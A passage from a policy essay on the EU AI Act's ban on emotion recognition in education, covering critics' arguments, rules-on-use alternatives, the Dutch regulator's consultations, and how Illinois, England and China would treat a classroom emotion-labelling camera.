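The Act permits tools that help autistic students and exempts much research, but one objection is that uncertainty about the rules will deter people from these lawful projects. A special school that cannot tell whether an app needs a CE mark, and reads about fines of up to €35 million, may decide not to buy it. An ethics committee may turn down a study of student volunteers that a court would have allowed. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. Clearer guidance on these uses would be the best remedy, and it would not require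 legislators to weaken the ban for ordinary lessons.

Even with clearer guidance, the ban would make it harder to find out whether legislators were right about the value of emotion recognition, because an EU school that took part in a controlled trial of it in ordinary lessons would probably breach the ban. Research in countries without a ban can supply some of the evidence, but it cannot fully show how the systems would work in European schools. The argument from power is a reason to accept this loss, since students in such a trial would also be under the school's authority.

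### Rules on use instead of a ban

Critics could also propose replacing the ban with rules about what schools do with the results. Horiuchi proposes a detailed version of this idea. The rules apply when technology produces a score, label or similar output about an identifiable person, and someone treats the output as evidence of how that person thinks, feels or attends. A supplier cannot avoid the rules by calling the score "engagement". Seven questions determine how strict the duties are, including whether the inference is hidden, whether it affects a major decision, and whether the person would lose something important by refusing.

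Under this scheme, a camera that scores attention in a compulsory lesson would probably fall into the strictest of three tiers for permitted systems. The school would have to validate it for that use, test it on different groups, submit it to independent review, let staff override it and, where feasible, offer an equivalent lesson without the camera. The scheme presumes a prohibition only in narrower cases, such as a school secretly inferring students' mental health and using the result to decide who can stay on a course.

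Such rules would target the harm more directly than the ban does, and they would cover inferences from text, which the ban leaves out. But they depend on schools being able to carry out a demanding assessment and regulators having time to check it. Several schools and universities fined or reprimanded over face recognition had failed to assess its risks properly. An alternative lesson would be hard to arrange for one student in a class of thirty. Horiuchi describes the scheme as a classification device that has not been empirically validated and does not want it to weaken existing prohibitions.

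Rules on use also work only if schools keep to the original purpose. EPIC cites cases where schools monitored students' online searches to prevent self-harm but ended up revealing students' sexual orientation to parents and administrators. It also cites a Center for Democracy and Technology report in which 58% of students said they had held back honest thoughts because of monitoring. These examples concern software that tracks online activity, so they show how school monitoring can expand but don't measure the effect of emotion recognition. The ban prevents that expansion by stopping schools from creating emotion labels.

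### Critics who want a wider ban

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked for comments on the ban in October 2024. EPIC replied that the ban should cover every context, with no medical or safety exception in schools and workplaces. It argued that safety systems perform badly and that less intrusive measures exist. One of its examples is an "aggression detector" for American schools, which developers trained on sounds from a Dutch pub district. When ProPublica tested it in 2019, cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off.

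EPIC overstates its case in places. It sums up Barrett and colleagues' review as "it doesn't work", but the review found that the link between faces and feelings is limited and variable. EPIC also asked the Dutch regulator to apply the ban without exceptions. A national authority has no power to do that for students, because the exceptions are part of an EU regulation. EPIC's fallback request, that the regulator interpret the exceptions narrowly, is close to the position the Commission took in its Guidelines two months later.

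Amnesty International (2024) and eight other organisations told the regulator that a ban should also apply outside schools and workplaces. The argument from power supports them, since a police officer or border guard has more power over a suspect or an asylum seeker than a school has over a student, and the suspect or asylum seeker is even less free to walk away. Yet the Act allows emotion recognition in policing and border control, classing it as high-risk. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* gives the example of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to detect lies during the questioning of migrants, with pilots planned in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Legislators may have had practical reasons to treat police and border work differently, but they cannot have relied on a consistent principle about power.

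The same inconsistency affects students outside school. A university may not use emotion recognition to detect a student's boredom in a lecture, but a shop may do so with its customers if it meets the rules for high-risk systems. The argument for a stricter rule in education is that students can change shops more easily than universities.

The ban's wording also leaves room for avoidance. In its reply, EPIC quoted Retorio, which sells AI coaching for customer service staff, as saying that its product falls outside the AI Act because it is only "checking facial expressions". Yet the product also suggests to employees what emotions others might see in their expressions. EPIC wants the ban to cover any system whose effect is to infer emotions. That would also make it harder for suppliers to avoid the ban by describing an attention score as a measure of head angle. According to EPIC, a Paris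 business school used eye tracking and facial analysis in 2017 to detect inattentive students in online classes, then notified both the student and the professor. A supplier could describe that system today without mentioning emotions.

The ban covers only biometric data, which leaves a wider gap. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026), a study of software that predicts emotions in dialogue, mostly from text, notes that the ban does not categorically cover text alone. A school could learn as much from an AI tutor that inferred frustration from a student's messages and reported it to her teacher as it could from a camera. Horiuchi therefore argues that the law should apply equally to the same judgement about a person, whatever data it comes from. The counterargument is that a student chooses her words more deliberately than her expressions, though she may not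 expect a tutoring program to report on her mood.

### What the Dutch regulator found

The Dutch authority published its summary of the replies, *Responses and next steps call ban emotion recognition* (2025), on 20 February 2025. Werner (2025) reports in *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban* that respondents worried about accuracy and intrusiveness, although some saw benefits in monitoring stress and personalising lessons. Respondents also found the Act unclear about "emotions", "intentions", "physical states" and biometric data. The Commission's Guidelines have since settled some of these questions, but not the dispute about intentions.

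The authority's second consultation, in April and May 2025, excluded schools and workplaces because the ban already applied there, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened consultation on societal use of emotion Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July 2025 the authority reported on emotion recognition in customer service, wearable devices and language models. It found that people do not always know when the technology is in use, and that it is often unclear how the systems work or whether their results are reliable. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP* (2025) calls the technology "dubious and risky".

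Unlike EPIC, the authority did not conclude that the EU should ban emotion recognition everywhere. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, called for great care and reliable technology, and said society should decide democratically whether to allow these systems at all. His position uses both arguments, since reliable technology would answer the objection about error, and he separately said that emotions touch people's autonomy.

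The findings do not come from tests of classroom systems, so they support the ban only indirectly. The authority was still examining the Act's limits in September 2026, when it organised a conference with the Open Universiteit. The programme, *Emotion Recognition Systems under the AI Act* (2026), included the question of whether the Act covers all uses of emotion recognition and reduces their risks enough.

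### The same camera outside the EU

The table compares how the law in four places would treat two versions of a hypothetical camera system at the front of a compulsory class. The first labels each student as interested, bored or confused, links the labels to names through a seating plan, shows them to the teacher and stores them for a term. The second also recognises faces.

| Place | Emotion labels only | With face recognition |
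|---|---|---|
| EU | Banned | Banned |
| Illinois, private school | Possibly lawful without consent | Needs written consent, unless the school is exempt |
| England | No specific ban, but hard to justify under data protection law | Also needs a parent's written consent for pupils under 18 |
| China, university | No specific ban; must be necessary, and students must be told | Normally needs separate consent and an alternative |

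Illinois has one of the strictest biometric privacy laws in the United States, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a private organisation collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell them in writing why it is doing so and how long it will keep the scan, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent breach or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one breach. Public schools are exempt, and courts have dismissed claims against several private universities because their student-loan activities brought them under an exemption for financial institutions.

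The Illinois law might not cover the first version of the camera. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Act covers face data only if the data can identify someone. Measurements of a lowered brow may not meet that test. Where the law does apply, it requires the student's signature but does less to protect her freedom to refuse. An employer may even make the release a condition of employment, and European regulators treat that kind of pressure as a reason to reject consent. The law also sets no accuracy standard for labels such as "bored". Texas has a similar consent rule for commercial uses, but only its attorney general can enforce it.

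Newer American rules on neural data would not help the student either. Horiuchi notes that California's definition covers measurements of the nervous system and expressly excludes information inferred from other sources. The law could therefore protect a measurement of boredom from a headband that reads brain activity, but not boredom inferred from a face.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU ban and relies on general data protection law. Its regulator, the ICO, warned organisations about emotion analysis in *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022). Computer Weekly's *ICO warns against using biometrics for emotional analysis* quotes the ICO's statement that such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever" and describes the warning as the ICO's first blanket warning that a technology was ineffective. Silicon Republic's *UK watchdog warns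 against the use of ‘immature’ emotion analysis tech* reports that Stephen Bonner, then a deputy commissioner, said the regulator had yet to see any emotion AI that satisfied data protection requirements.

An English school that installed the camera would therefore find it hard to defend, but would not need permission to use it. The law requiring parental consent applies to systems that identify pupils, so it would cover only the second version. The ICO listed emotion inference as an emerging risk in its June 2025 strategy (Biometric Update, *New AI and biometrics strategy launched by UK ICO*). Its guidance on systems that sort people by emotion was still unfinished when BABL AI's *ICO Unveils Guidance on Lawful Biometric Recognition* described it. The regulator's plans for 2026–27 include a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, from which schools may learn more (Biometric Update,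 *UK ICO plans guidance to build public confidence in AI, biometrics deployments*).

British guidance objects mainly that the technology makes errors, so a perfectly accurate system would overcome its main objection. A school would still have to show that using the system was fair and proportionate, and its power over students could count against it there.

In China, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires organisations to have a clear purpose, collect no more data than they need and tell people how they use it. Biometric data count as sensitive, so an organisation must show a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, and needs separate consent if consent is its legal basis. For children under 14, a parent or guardian must agree. Under rules in force since June 2025, an organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would achieve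 the same purpose. A university that used the second version of the camera to take the roll should therefore offer an alternative, such as signing in.

Those rules concern identifying people, so they would not cover a camera that only labels emotions or counts raised heads. The general law would still apply if the records could be linked to students, but a university could argue that it needs the records to manage teaching and so does not need consent. Much would then depend on the university's own judgement of what is necessary. Nanjing University cited no legal duty when it stopped counting raised heads, and another Chinese university could decide to count them. An EU university could not lawfully label its students' emotions even if every student agreed.
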